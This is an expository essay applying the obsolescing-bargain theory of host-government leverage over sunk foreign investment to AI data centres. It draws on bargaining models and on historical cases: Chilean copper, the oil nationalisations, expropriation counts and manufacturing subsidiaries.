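# The obsolescing bargain and AI data centres: what leverage host governments gain once the investment is built

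## The theory: why sunk capital shifts bargaining power

The obsolescing bargain is the theory that the terms of an investment agreement between a foreign company and a host government (the government of the territory where the investment stands) shift in the government's favour after the company has spent its money there. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, named the idea in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, and had mainly mines and oilfields in mind. Charles Kindleberger had suggested two years earlier that a host's bargaining strength might grow with time.

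Companies are now spending very large sums on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), which house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Some host governments would like a say in how the owners protect these sites and in what the models may do. Vernon's theory seems suited to the question of whether a finished data centre gives a government that say.

### Vernon's account

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes a bargain in which the company is in the stronger position before entry. It can invest in several other countries, and it brings technology and skills that the host lacks, so the host offers tax relief and other incentives. Both sides still expect to gain, because the company will not accept less than its capital would earn elsewhere and the government will not accept terms worse than leaving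 the ore in the ground. Within those limits, the first agreement tends to be close to the company's preferred terms.

Then the company builds, and a mine shaft cannot follow it home. In the language of Eden and colleagues, the assets turn into hostages.

At about the same time, the risk falls and the host learns more about the business. If half of all new mines fail, a company that spends 100 on each must earn at least 200 from every mine that works to break even overall. A minister who looks at a working mine ten years later sees a company that has doubled its money. The risk of failure that justified the terms has gone, and the terms look worse still if profits exceed every forecast and flow abroad. Meanwhile, officials learn to read the accounts, local engineers learn the work, and local firms appear that might replace the foreign one.

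The government then makes new demands, which can range from a higher tax to outright seizure. Many fall in between, as part of a series of taxes, rules and conditions that drains an investment of its value without formal seizure (creeping expropriation). Rich democracies make such demands too. The United Kingdom raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982.

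The title of Vernon's book *Sovereignty at Bay* suggests the opposite, that companies corner governments. In *Sovereignty at Bay: Twenty Years After*, Vernon (1993) advised young authors to "resist a title that carries only half the message".

### The bargain in symbols

Let K be the full cost of building a plant, V the value to the company of continuing to operate it, and S the amount the company could recover if it left and sold or moved the plant. Let D be the cost to the company of the host's new demands. All four are present values, which discount money in future years.

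Before construction, the company goes ahead only if the project's value, V, minus the host's expected demands, D, is at least the cost of building, K. After construction, K has been spent whether the company stays or leaves, so it stays as long as V − D is greater than S, the amount it could recover by leaving. The most the host can demand therefore rises from V − K to V − S. Economists call V − S the quasi-rent, which is what an asset earns in its present use above what it would earn in its next best one. The increase in the host's maximum demand, K − S, equals the sunk investment, the part of the building cost that the company cannot recover.

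Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, is worth 120 to the company in operation and would fetch 30 if the company left. The host can demand at most 20 before construction, but up to 90 afterwards. If it demands 60 once the plant is built, the company keeps 60 by staying and 30 by leaving, so it stays, even though it has lost 40 on the venture. The company would not have built the plant if it had been certain of this demand. If it had thought the demand only possible, it would have built only if it put the chance at one in three or less, since 120 − 60/3 is 100. If the machinery were easier to resell and would fetch 80, the most the host could demand after construction would fall to 40.

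The host may get less than the ceiling, because it also loses something if the company leaves. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, model the talks as a Nash bargain, in which each party's share depends on what it would have if the talks failed. In their model, two equal partners agree on equal shares before construction. After construction, the company would lose its investment to the host if talks broke down, so renegotiation leaves the company with less. The table applies the same reasoning to the invented plant above, giving each side its fallback plus half of whatever an agreement adds.

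| Situation | Company's fallback | Host's fallback | Company receives | Host receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 100 (unspent) | 0 | 110 | 10 |
| Built; the company can leave freely | 30 | 0 | 75 | 45 |
| Built; the host can seize the plant and sell it | 0 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Built; the host can seize the plant and run it at two-thirds of its value | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The company recovers its cost of 100 only under the division agreed before construction. A host that could run the plant itself gets a far better deal than one that could only sell it for parts, even though neither seizes anything. The first host can push the company's share below the 30 it would have received by leaving, because a government ready to seize the plant can also prevent the company from leaving.

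D can also be a rule rather than a payment, such as a rule on inspections, staffing or security. In the model, the company accepts any such rule that costs it less than V − S. A rule that costs the company little but that the government values highly is therefore easier to obtain than a tax the government values equally.

### Hold-up and time inconsistency

Economists call the general problem hold-up. One party makes an investment it cannot undo, and the other then demands better terms. Oliver Williamson (1975) and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) studied it in dealings between private firms. A supplier that builds a factory suited to a single customer faces the same risk as the mining company, and if it foresees the danger, it builds too little. Klein et al. suggested that the two firms could merge or rely on long-term contracts, written or tacit. Thomas and Worrall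 (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite a remark by Klein et al. that the argument also bears on private investment in politically unstable countries.

Those cures work badly when one of the parties is a state. A state and a company cannot merge, and although they can set up a joint venture, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out that the host could still threaten to withdraw the venture's right to operate unless it received more of the shares. A contract is not much safer. The parties may choose the law of New York or London, but no court there can inflict a heavy penalty on a foreign sovereign. Mining companies still ask for stabilisation clauses, which freeze the law applied to a project or compensate the investor if it changes, typically for 20 to 60 years. Mongolia provided for such agreements in its Minerals Law of 1997, which the United States Geological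 Survey described as the most liberal of its kind in the world. In 2006, when metal prices were high, Mongolia introduced a windfall profits tax. Investment treaties, which usually let a company claim compensation before an international tribunal (investor–state arbitration), have worked better in Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal's judgement, though governments have continued to expropriate despite them.

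The host can lose as well as the company. Before construction it wants to promise restraint, and may mean it, but once the plant stands it gains by breaking the promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, known as time inconsistency, for economic policy in 1977. A plan that is best today stops being best later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982) applied the idea to foreign investment. Investors foresee what the host will want to do and change their plans to avoid it, which leaves the host worse off than if it could have bound itself to its promise. In the example above, a host that cannot make its promise believable gets nothing, when it might have had 10.

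Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal describe another way a bargain can become outdated, one that doesn't depend on sunk capital. Let P be the share of a resource's profits that leaves the country with the company. A higher P attracts more investment and so raises total profits, R, but it reduces the host's share. The host does best where the gain from a small increase in P equals the loss, at ∂R/∂P = R/(1 − P). As the country develops, it depends less on the company's skills, and in their model the best P falls. Any fixed share agreed when the country is poor will therefore look too generous once it is richer. A government could reach that view without opportunism, and the argument is close to Vernon's point about learning.

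### What restrains a host that wants more investment

The argument so far has assumed a single investment. Most governments expect to want another, and that changes the calculation. Thomas and Worrall (1994), in the published version of *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, ask what agreement could survive without a court to enforce it. It would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side gains more by keeping to it than by breaking it. There must also be no known last round of investment. If there were, the government would seize the investment in that round, so the company would foresee this and stay away. The round before would then become the last, and the same reasoning would apply to it.

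In each period of their model the company first decides how much to invest. Chance, which may stand for the world price, then settles how much the investment yields. The government decides how much of the yield to keep, and it can keep everything. If it takes more than they agreed, the company never invests again, and the country cannot produce without it. Write r for this period's output, t for the host's agreed payment, W for the value to the host of the relationship from next period on, and δ for the discount factor, the worth today of a dollar next period. A host that cares only about the total amount will refrain from seizure if

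t + δW ≥ r.

One of Thomas and Worrall's examples shows how patient a government must be to leave the company its share. The efficient investment is 1 a year, which yields 4 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, with even odds. To recover its investment on average, the company needs 2 from every good year, which leaves at most 2 for the host. In a good year, the government can seize all 4 and get nothing ever after, or take 2 and expect an average of 1 in every later year. It will hold back only if those later years are worth at least 2 to it today, which requires a discount factor, δ, of two-thirds or more. A government that values next year's dollar at 50 cents would seize the 4. The company can still make a deal with such a government, but Thomas and Worrall's formulas then limit long-run investment to about 44 per cent of the efficient amount.

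Even a patient government does not get full investment at once. If δ is seven-eighths and the company sets the opening terms, the same formulas give a first investment of about 26 per cent of the efficient level. Investment rises to about 43, 70 and then 100 per cent after the first, second and third good years, and does not change after bad years. The host receives its first payment in the third good year. The payments are delayed to give the host a reason to keep to the deal, and the more it still expects to receive, the more the company is willing to invest.

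The value of the company's future returns therefore declines over time, as Vernon observed, but here both sides planned the decline from the start. A tax holiday followed by full taxation fits this pattern. So a rising government share does not by itself show that a government broke its word, because the company may always have expected to pay it. To find hold-up, one has to look for a demand not foreseen in the first agreement.

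The threat that restrains the government in the model is severe, perhaps too severe to believe. After a seizure both parties would gain by starting again, so the company may well return. When Thomas and Worrall allow for that in a simpler example, the δ needed to sustain efficient investment rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Governments that expect to lose office soon may fall short of either figure. Models also differ on the effect of a larger investment. In Thomas and Worrall's model it raises the temptation to seize, especially in good years, when there is most to take. Cole and English, in *Direct Investment*, study a model in which a host may seize out of desperation as well as opportunism, and find that under reasonable assumptions more investment makes seizure less likely.

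The record of outright seizure is consistent with considerable restraint by governments. Thomas and Worrall cite a count of at least 1,535 firms that governments in 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Those firms held 4.4 per cent of the book value of foreign-owned business in those countries. (An estimate for 1956 to 1972 is much higher, with nearly 20 per cent of assets taken without compensation, but Cuba accounts for most of it.) Low figures are weak evidence of restraint, though, because they leave out the plants that companies never built for fear of seizure.

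Penalties from the investor's home country have a poor record. The Hickenlooper Amendment required the American president to suspend aid to any government that took American property and did not meet its obligations under international law within six months. The United States invoked it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several oil companies. With the aid already lost, Sri Lanka nationalised almost all the remaining facilities.

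### The conditions on which the theory depends

Five features of an investment determine how much leverage its host government gains, and they can be used to compare a copper mine, a power station and a data centre.

1. *The share of the capital that is sunk.* This is K − S as a fraction of K. Size alone is a poor guide: *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* reports that the size of an investment appears not to play a significant role in government policies on foreign ownership. A very large investment that its owner can easily resell gives the host little.

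2. *The life of the asset.* In Thomas and Worrall's version with durable capital, a host that seizes gets the year's output and the remaining plant as well, so slow depreciation raises the prize. An asset that needs frequent replacement keeps bringing the company back to the entry decision. Suppose that an ageing plant needs 60 of new machinery to earn another 90, and that the site as it stands would fetch 10. The company will pay only if 90 − 60 − D is at least 10, so the host can ask for no more than 20. Once the machinery is in, and the whole would fetch 40, the host can ask for 50. Its leverage rises and falls with each replacement.

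3. *The host's ability to run the asset.* The last two rows of the table above show what this is worth. Companies know it, and some choose technology that is hard to operate without their help. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that where technology keeps changing and production is integrated across countries, the bargain obsolesces very slowly, and the company's relative power may even increase.

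4. *Control of inputs and markets.* A host may hold a plant and still lack the spare parts, the software or the customers. Spreading the stages of production over several countries has this effect, and so does exporting mainly to other branches of the same company. Seizure then destroys most of V, and the threat of it loses force.

5. *The need for further investment.* A host that wants the next project has a reason to treat the present one well. Companies can manufacture that reason by building in instalments. Theodore Moran found chemical and petrochemical firms departing from the best engineering plan so that they would have something new to offer when governments pressed them. Imperial Oil did much the same at Cold Lake in Canada, where it cancelled a tar sands project in 1981 and later resumed it in six separate stages.

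Mining in the 1960s met most of these conditions, but manufacturing often did not. Eden and colleagues wrote in 2004 that many in their field thought the model had outlived its usefulness, a view they rejected.

### Why the question arises for AI data centres

Governments have begun to treat the location of AI computing as a source of influence. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argue that the countries hosting the buildout will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. In March 2026 the Australian government published expectations for data-centre developers on the national interest, energy, water, jobs and innovation. The United States Studies Centre's *Powering the cloud* describes them as part of a broader shift towards shaping how companies develop these sites.

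The entry stage already looks much as Vernon described it. According to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*, US states and localities compete for sites, and officials negotiate power, permits and incentives in a hurry, with little leverage. If the theory carries over, their position should improve once the data centres are built. They could then ask for more tax, or for security terms, which protect a site, its chips and the models on it from theft, sabotage or misuse. They might even ask for safety terms, which govern how developers test, deploy, monitor or withdraw their models.

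No published work appears to apply the obsolescing bargain to AI data centres by name, so its use here is an analogy to be tested. One reason to doubt the analogy is that only part of the investment is fixed. The building and grid connection stay in place, but the company can remove the chips and must replace them every few years, so the host's leverage depends partly on how much each part costs. Another is that a mining country owns the ore, which remains after the company leaves, whereas a country with a data centre supplies land and electricity. The chips and models usually come from abroad, so a government that drove the company out might be left with a large building and a good grid connection but no chips or models to use there.

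## Chilean copper and the oil nationalisations

Much of the evidence for the obsolescing bargain comes from copper and oil, and Chile is the classic case. In the 1950s two American companies owned its large copper mines. Anaconda had Chuquicamata and Kennecott had El Teniente. Copper earned Chile most of its foreign currency, so decisions that executives made in New York could greatly raise or lower the Chilean government's revenue. *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (Moran, 1975) describes how realising that it depends on such outside decisions can lead a country to take control of the industry.

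### Chile from 1955 to 1971

Chile imposed hard terms on the copper companies before it offered generous ones. By the early 1950s it was making them buy pesos at an artificial exchange rate, which worked as a tax, and in 1952 it took over the sale of their copper. The companies invested little. When the copper price fell after the Korean War, the state's inexperienced sellers asked too high a price and built up a large unsold stock. In 1955 Congress passed a more generous law, which Chileans called the New Deal (Nuevo Trato). It ended the special exchange rate and taxed profits at 50 per cent, plus a surcharge that shrank as a mine's output rose. The mines were decades old, but Chile wanted new investment, so it had to bargain almost as if the companies were entering for the first time.

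Anaconda responded by opening another mine, El Salvador, in 1959. Kennecott invested much less. Output grew more slowly than Chile had hoped, and the government raised taxes again in the early 1960s. Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner* describes a long series of tax measures and exchange regulations that increased Chile's share of the mines' revenue. By 1964 Kennecott was paying more than 80 per cent of its Chilean profits in tax.

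The 1955 law also set up a government Copper Department. Its officials could not have run a mine, but they collected figures on costs, prices and sales, and could check what the companies told them.

Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat who won the presidency in 1964, wanted a share of ownership as well as the tax. Kennecott sold the state 51 per cent of El Teniente under an agreement that took effect in 1967. Anaconda agreed to sell only a quarter of a new mine, Exótica, and kept all of Chuquicamata and El Salvador. Resources reports that the companies received assurances on their taxes in return for expanding the industry and arranging the finance. Anaconda's arrangement lasted about two years. The Vietnam War had pushed up demand for copper, and Anaconda's profits had become hard to defend in Chilean politics. In 1969 Frei pressed the company into selling 51 per cent of its two older mines,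 with the rest to follow later.

By then Chile could do far more for itself. In 1966 it set a copper price well above the one American producers were charging, and buyers paid it. A state Copper Corporation now took part in marketing. Norman Gall, a journalist who wrote about the mines after the nationalisation, notes that Anaconda and Kennecott had developed an experienced Chilean staff. But Chile still relied on the companies to plan and finance new capacity, and on American suppliers for many spare parts.

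Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in late 1970 and proposed a constitutional amendment to fully nationalise the large mines. Congress passed it unanimously in July 1971. Even conservatives voted for it, though they had been the companies' natural allies. Many of them were landowners, and the US government had spent the 1960s urging Chile to carry out land reform.

The amendment based compensation on book value, the value of the mines in the companies' accounts, and let the president deduct "excess profits" going back to 1955. Allende counted any yearly profit above 10 per cent of book value as excess. The comptroller general, who had to set the compensation, calculated it in October 1971. For El Teniente, he started with a book value of about $319 million. He deducted $410 million for excess profits and about $219 million more, mostly to reverse an upward revaluation that Frei's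 government had accepted when it bought its share. By this calculation, Kennecott owed Chile about $310 million. The figure for Anaconda's two older mines was also negative.

The companies appealed to a special tribunal, which ruled that it could not review the president's decree on excess profits because the decree was a political act. *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, records the dissent of Enrique Urrutia Manzano, the president of the Supreme Court. He argued that the amendment gave the tribunal power to review the deductions as well as the compensation.

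Nobody investing in 1955 could have foreseen a charge on sixteen years of profits that earlier governments had already taxed. The deduction is therefore much clearer evidence of hold-up than the tax increases of the early 1960s, which both sides may have expected from the start.

It is harder to say how far growing skill explains the nationalisation. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, compares Allende with Juan Perón of Argentina, Víctor Paz of Bolivia and João Goulart of Brazil. All four leaned towards state ownership, and all began with armed forces that at least deferred to them, but only Allende seized foreign companies in every major part of the economy. Kennedy argues that this was because foreigners still dominated Chile's most important industry, whereas in the other three countries the state had already nationalised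 such industries or foreigners had never controlled them. The comparison is a weak test because it covers only four countries, which differ in many other ways. The two explanations are also compatible, since resentment of dependence could explain why a government wants to take over a mine even if experience gives it the confidence to run one.

### How Kennecott and Anaconda protected themselves

Kennecott had prepared for a seizure since 1964, when it offered to sell a majority of El Teniente before anyone forced it to. The terms favoured Kennecott. Chile agreed to pay $80 million for its 51 per cent and to cut the combined tax on Kennecott's profits from 80 to 44 per cent. Kennecott had kept $20 of every $100 the mine earned. With 49 per cent of the mine and the lower tax, it would keep about $27, and the mine was about to expand.

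Kennecott then arranged for other parties to pay for the expansion and to suffer if it failed:

- It lent the $80 million to the new joint company and had the Chilean state guarantee repayment, under the law of New York. The United States government insured the loan.
- The Export-Import Bank, an American government lender, provided another $110 million.
- Kennecott signed long-term sales contracts with European and Asian customers and raised $45 million by selling the right to collect payment under them to banks and trading houses in Europe and Japan.

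A Chilean government that seized the mine would now be in dispute with customers and creditors on three continents. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, calls this spreading the risk and raising the cost of nationalisation. In terms of the bargaining model, Kennecott reduced what the host stood to gain by expelling it. The company could not increase what it would recover by leaving, because the mine could not be moved.

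Anaconda relied on its ownership for protection. It had put much more of its own money into Chile after 1955 than Kennecott had, and it had no comparable network of creditors. It was also more exposed, since Chile supplied most of its profits, while Kennecott had large mines in the United States.

Kennecott's preparations did not prevent the nationalisation, and the comptroller general treated the company more harshly than Anaconda. The preparations did help afterwards. Early in 1972 a New York court froze Chilean state assets at Kennecott's request, and Allende's government agreed to honour about $85 million of the guaranteed debt. When Chile later stopped paying, American government insurance covered most of what was left. Kennecott also sued in several European countries for the proceeds of copper shipped from El Teniente, which made buyers nervous.

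The main settlements came only after the military coup of September 1973. *Compensating the Multinationals* (1975) reports that the companies stood to receive far more from the military government than under the 1971 terms. In 1974 the new government agreed to pay Anaconda $253 million and Kennecott $68 million, mostly in promissory notes. Time's *Return to El Teniente?* gives Anaconda's own estimate of its losses as $462 million and Kennecott's as $365 million, so Anaconda settled for 55 per cent of its estimate and Kennecott for 19 per cent.

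Those percentages understate how well Kennecott did compared with Anaconda, which had prepared less. Kennecott's claim rested on the generous valuation of the 1960s, and it also recovered most of the $80 million loan. Altogether it received roughly $150 million for a mine valued in its books at about $69 million before 1964, and it had risked almost no new money of its own. Anaconda lost the source of most of its profits, and an oil company, Atlantic Richfield, bought it in 1977. Kennecott's strategy probably worked, though its mines at home would have left it better off than Anaconda whatever it had signed in Chile.

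### Oil and the weakest company

The oil companies began in an even stronger position. *The Role of Expropriation*, a 1981 law article, explains that they alone decided how much to produce and set the posted price of Persian Gulf oil, on which host governments based their taxes. In 1951 Mohammed Mossadegh's government in Iran nationalised the holdings of the British company that is now BP. The large companies kept Iranian oil off the world market and pumped more in neighbouring countries. Iran's exports almost stopped, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed Mossadegh.

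Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, argues that the Mexican nationalisation of 1938 and the Iranian one of 1951 discouraged other governments from takeovers, because they showed that the companies could shut a country out of its markets. A host government could have the sunk capital on its soil and still be unable to sell the oil.

In 1968 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) declared that its members could seek a share in existing concessions on the grounds of "changing circumstances". This argument is close to a legal version of Vernon's theory.

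Libya made the first breakthrough. Its oil had become especially valuable after the Suez Canal closed in 1967, because tankers from the Gulf then had to go round Africa, while Libyan oil only had to cross the Mediterranean. In early 1970 Muammar Gaddafi's government, which had taken power in 1969, demanded a higher posted price from the oil companies. It concentrated on Occidental Petroleum, a fairly small American company whose oil production outside the United States was nearly all in Libya. Between May and August the government cut Occidental's permitted production by more than a third, officially to conserve the oilfields.

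Armand Hammer, who ran Occidental, asked Exxon (then called Standard Oil of New Jersey) to sell him replacement oil at close to cost. Exxon refused, and in September Occidental gave in. It accepted an immediate rise of 30 cents a barrel in the posted price, small annual increases after that, and a tax rate of 58 per cent instead of 50. The other companies in Libya accepted similar terms within weeks.

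A comparison of two hypothetical companies shows why Occidental went first. One has ten equal oilfields in ten countries, and the other has a single field in Libya. If Libya stops production, the larger company loses a tenth of its output, but it can make up much of the loss from its other fields and keep its customers. The smaller company has nothing to sell. Giving in is also riskier for the larger company, because nine other governments may then ask for the same terms, whereas the smaller company pays more only in Libya. The smaller company therefore has less ability to resist and less reason to.

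Exxon stood to gain from helping Occidental hold out against Libya, but decided the gain did not justify supplying a competitor with cheap oil. The companies recognised the mistake, and in January 1971 those operating in Libya agreed to supply one another if the government cut anyone's production. By then the Libyan terms were spreading, and in February the Gulf's oil-producing states won a higher price and a minimum tax rate of 55 per cent.

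Libya had not yet taken over any of these companies' property. A production limit, which officials enforced under existing rules, was enough because one company could not withstand it. The Libyan case of 1970 is therefore a better guide than the Chilean nationalisation to what a host can obtain while the investor stays.

Algeria took 51 per cent of the French oil companies' interests in February 1971, and Libya nationalised BP's interests that December. Kobrin finds that these North African takeovers ended the reluctance to nationalise that Iran's defeat had created. Mahdavi (2014) argues more generally that each nationalisation makes the next one elsewhere substantially easier. Iraq followed in 1972, Venezuela took over its industry at the start of 1976, and Saudi Arabia bought out its American partners in stages, finishing in 1980.

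### Venezuela in 2007

Venezuela went through much of the cycle a second time. In the 1990s its government invited foreign companies back to develop the very heavy oil of the Orinoco belt, which needs expensive plants to make it saleable. It offered a royalty (a charge on output rather than profit) of only 1 per cent in the early years. After the companies had built the plants and the oil price had risen, Hugo Chávez's government ended the low royalty in 2004 and raised the rate to a third in 2006. It also increased income tax on the projects from 34 to 50 per cent.

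After these steps of creeping expropriation, the government took formal control in 2007 by requiring that the state oil company, PDVSA, own a majority of each project. *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, a VoxEU article by three economists, reports that ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned investments worth billions of dollars, while Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil gave up control but kept minority stakes. Exxon and Conoco later took their claims to arbitration.

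The companies that stayed presumably judged that a minority share on poor terms was worth more than a claim for compensation. All the companies, including those that left, had sunk their capital, but they made different choices, perhaps because they disagreed about what a future government would do or about the example they would set for other host governments.

### What seizure cost the hosts

A government that takes over a mine or an oilfield may lose much of what made it valuable. The CIA reported a serious loss of technicians and weaker labour discipline at Chile's mines. It thought output would probably fall as much as 20 per cent behind plan for at least a year or so. It estimated that if the gap persisted, Chile could earn some $600 million less between 1971 and 1976 than under the existing agreements. Chile would then be worse off after 1973 even if it paid no compensation.

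The agency was not neutral, as it had tried to stop Allende from becoming president. Still, output fell well short of the expansion that Kennecott and Anaconda had planned. Domestic politics caused some of the damage. Gall mentions the dismissal of 40 people after a failed supervisors' strike. He also reports Moran's argument that Chile chose a bad time, when copper was becoming plentiful because the extraordinary demand from the Vietnam War was fading and new mines were opening elsewhere.

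Retaliation added to the losses. *Compensating the Multinationals* describes how the dispute led to legal and commercial reprisals and contributed to a policy of economic isolation by the American government and international organisations it strongly influenced. The effect of the copper dispute is impossible to separate out, because Washington also opposed Allende for other reasons and his government's own policies were causing severe inflation.

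The long-term record is less one-sided. Kennedy judges that mass expropriation has generally had negative economic consequences, and according to VoxEU, oil seizures have reduced countries' output and national income. Yet Chile never gave the mines back, and the state company Codelco still runs them. Time reported that even the generals who overthrew Allende had no thought of returning them. Saudi Arabia avoided much of the disruption because it paid its American partners, kept them on as contractors and went on selling them oil. Iran, by contrast, broke in 1951 with the only companies able to market its oil.

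### Counting expropriations

The famous cases can mislead because scholars study the governments that nationalised and hear less about those that did not. Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs*, treated expropriation as one of several ways host governments try to make a subsidiary follow national policy instead of its parent's global strategy. His counts of takeovers in developing countries, which he later extended to cover 1960 to 1979, became the standard record.

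His unit was an "act", meaning the forced sale or surrender of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. The seizure of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka in one year therefore counts the same as the seizure of Anaconda's Chilean mines. The annual total rose from single figures at the start of the 1960s to a peak of 83 acts in 1975, then fell to 17 in 1979. Minor (1994) continued the series from 1980 to 1992 and found that the decline continued, with the annual count reaching zero by the late 1980s.

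Kennedy, using the same records with data up to 1985, finds that a small share of governments carried out most of the seizures. Of 598 acts in 79 countries, 28 governments committed 374, or more than 62 per cent. Those 28 were fewer than a tenth of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries during the period, though nearly all of the governments presumably had some foreign capital sunk in their territory.

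Kennedy looked for what those 28 governments had in common. Nineteen took power by force or through a violent struggle for independence. Seven, including Allende's, took power peacefully, and he treats the other two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, as possible exceptions. Most ruled countries that had recently been colonies or where foreign companies controlled an important natural resource, and most had a nationalist leader with the army's support. Sunk capital gave many other governments the same opportunity, but they left foreign companies alone.

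The count, however, covers only forced transfers of ownership, the most drastic step available to governments. It omits lesser demands, such as those Libya won from Occidental in 1970, so it does not measure how often terms shifted against investors who stayed.

Political turmoil explains little of the variation in expropriation between countries. David Jodice studied 50 developing countries between 1968 and 1976 and reported that internal war was among the more important influences on expropriation. Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, tried to reproduce the result with the published versions of Jodice's data. He found that internal war accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation, and that it had decreased from the previous decade in 35 of the 50 countries. Jodice's strongest factor was economic trouble, measured by unstable export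 earnings, and Minor's other research largely confirmed it. Minor suggests that economic trouble causes both the unrest and the seizures.

For oil, though, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments between 1960 and 2006 were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. An earlier version, which they summarised for VoxEU, covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002. They compared the oil price with its long-term trend and measured institutions by the constraints on a country's leader and by its level of democracy. Both measures gave the same result, and the same country was more likely to seize oil companies in periods when its institutions were weaker.

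If the price of oil doubles, a government could raise its tax and leave the efficient foreign company to produce the oil, and both would gain, so it is puzzling that governments seize these companies instead. A government could also write a tax that rises with the price into the original contract. But it both enforces the contract and is a party to it. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, a very high price can then make seizure worth more to the government than future production, unless courts and legislators restrain the country's leaders.

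An oilfield's capital is equally sunk whether oil sells for $20 a barrel or $80. The findings therefore imply that the timing of a host's demands depends mostly on what the asset is earning, and that an investor can face no demands for years and still be vulnerable in the next boom. Mining fits this pattern less well, since Chile completed its nationalisation when the copper boom was already fading, although it had forced Anaconda to sell two years earlier, near the boom's peak.

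### Why the seizures declined

Kennedy sets out four reasons that Kobrin gave in 1984 for the decline:

1. Governments had already nationalised nearly all the foreign mines and oilfields by 1976.
2. Colonial rule was receding into the past, and attitudes to foreign companies had become more practical.
3. Governments had acquired the administrative and technical skill to control companies by regulation.
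4. Higher oil prices and growing debts had left many countries in greater need of foreign capital.

Kobrin thought governments' growing skill was the most important factor. A government that cannot audit a mining company's accounts or check its export prices may see ownership as the only way to get its share. Once it has competent tax inspectors and engineers, it can raise its revenue or change the company's conduct while the company keeps supplying capital and finding customers. On this view, the bargain kept shifting towards the host after 1976, but in ways that counts of seizures don't measure.

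Kennedy objects that Iran carried out a mass expropriation in 1979 and 1980, although few developing countries had shown as much ability to regulate foreign firms. Its revolutionaries wanted to remove the Shah's foreign allies and did not much care about the consequences. He also doubts the fourth reason, because although debt might restrain a government for a time, if dependence on foreigners provokes seizures, more dependence should eventually provoke more. He therefore thought expropriation could return, particularly if foreign companies regained control of strategic industries.

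Minor disagreed, arguing that governments had learned how badly many state companies performed and were unlikely to want them back. In any case, foreign investors were buying only about a tenth of the enterprises that states were selling.

The later record partly supports each of them. Seizures became more frequent again after the mid-1990s but stayed far below the level of the 1970s. They were concentrated in mining and oil and tended to follow mineral prices, as Guriev and colleagues would predict. Governments that had let foreign companies back into those industries, as Venezuela had, again had foreign assets to seize, which supports Kobrin's first reason and Kennedy's warning.

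The evidence for the growth of regulation is more indirect. Governments became more capable in the same years that they ran out of foreign mines to nationalise, so the timing cannot separate the two explanations. But individual cases show that the method works. Britain took a much larger share of North Sea oil revenue by raising taxes, and Libya changed the world oil market by limiting production. Venezuela also raised royalties and taxes first, and the companies kept producing under those terms until the government demanded control.

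## Factories, power stations and solar farms after they were built

In several ways, an AI data centre is more like a factory or a power station than a copper mine. Its technology changes quickly, it depends on suppliers and customers abroad, and it needs the local electricity grid. Governments have often reopened agreements with the owners of factories and power stations, but sunk capital alone does not reliably predict when they do so or how much they gain.

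### Manufacturing subsidiaries

Kobrin's 1987 study tested whether the pattern found in mining and oil also held for factories. He started with 203 large American companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad. He dropped oil and mining companies, conglomerates that fitted no single industry, and companies in industries that mainly export, such as aircraft. Of the remaining 162 companies, 139 had factories in developing countries. His final data covered 563 of their subsidiaries in 49 countries.

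Kobrin measured the outcome of each bargain by the share of the subsidiary that the American parent owned, since many governments wanted foreign companies to take local partners. A parent cannot own more than 100 per cent, however much bargaining power it has, so he used a Tobit model, a type of regression that allows for such limits. He related ownership to features of the host country, such as the size of its economy, and of the industry, such as its research spending. He measured how far an industry spread its production across countries by the share of American parents' exports that went to their own affiliates.

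Bargaining power helped explain ownership, but Kobrin found no built-in tendency for that power to shift to the host. He thought it might shift where the technology was mature and the factory operated largely independently. In computers and electronics, where neither was true, the host had little chance to catch up. American parent companies spent about $37.6 billion on research at home in 1982, while research by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries came to $260 million.

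The study is weaker evidence about change over time because Kobrin compared subsidiaries with one another instead of following each one from its opening, so he had to infer how bargains would develop. Ownership can also be a misleading measure of bargaining success. A 60 per cent share is a poor result for a company that wanted all of a subsidiary, but a good one for a company that wanted only two-thirds when the government wanted to limit it to 40 per cent. A company may also keep full ownership by making other concessions. In 1985 Mexico let IBM own all of a new computer factory after the company agreed to invest much more and export most of the output.

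Eden and colleagues summarise case studies that follow bargains over time. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found that Mexico had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered, when they wanted access to its market. Once the factories were running, Mexican suppliers and dealers depended on the carmakers, whose bargaining power grew. Sushil Vachani studied foreign subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985 and found that advanced technology and large investments helped companies keep their terms over a series of negotiations.

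A host that presses such a company can lose it, as India lost IBM. A 1973 law required many foreign firms to cut their stakes in their Indian businesses to 40 per cent. IBM refused and left in 1978, and India turned to other suppliers and to its own firms. IBM's business there was largely leasing older machines, so it had little to lose by leaving.

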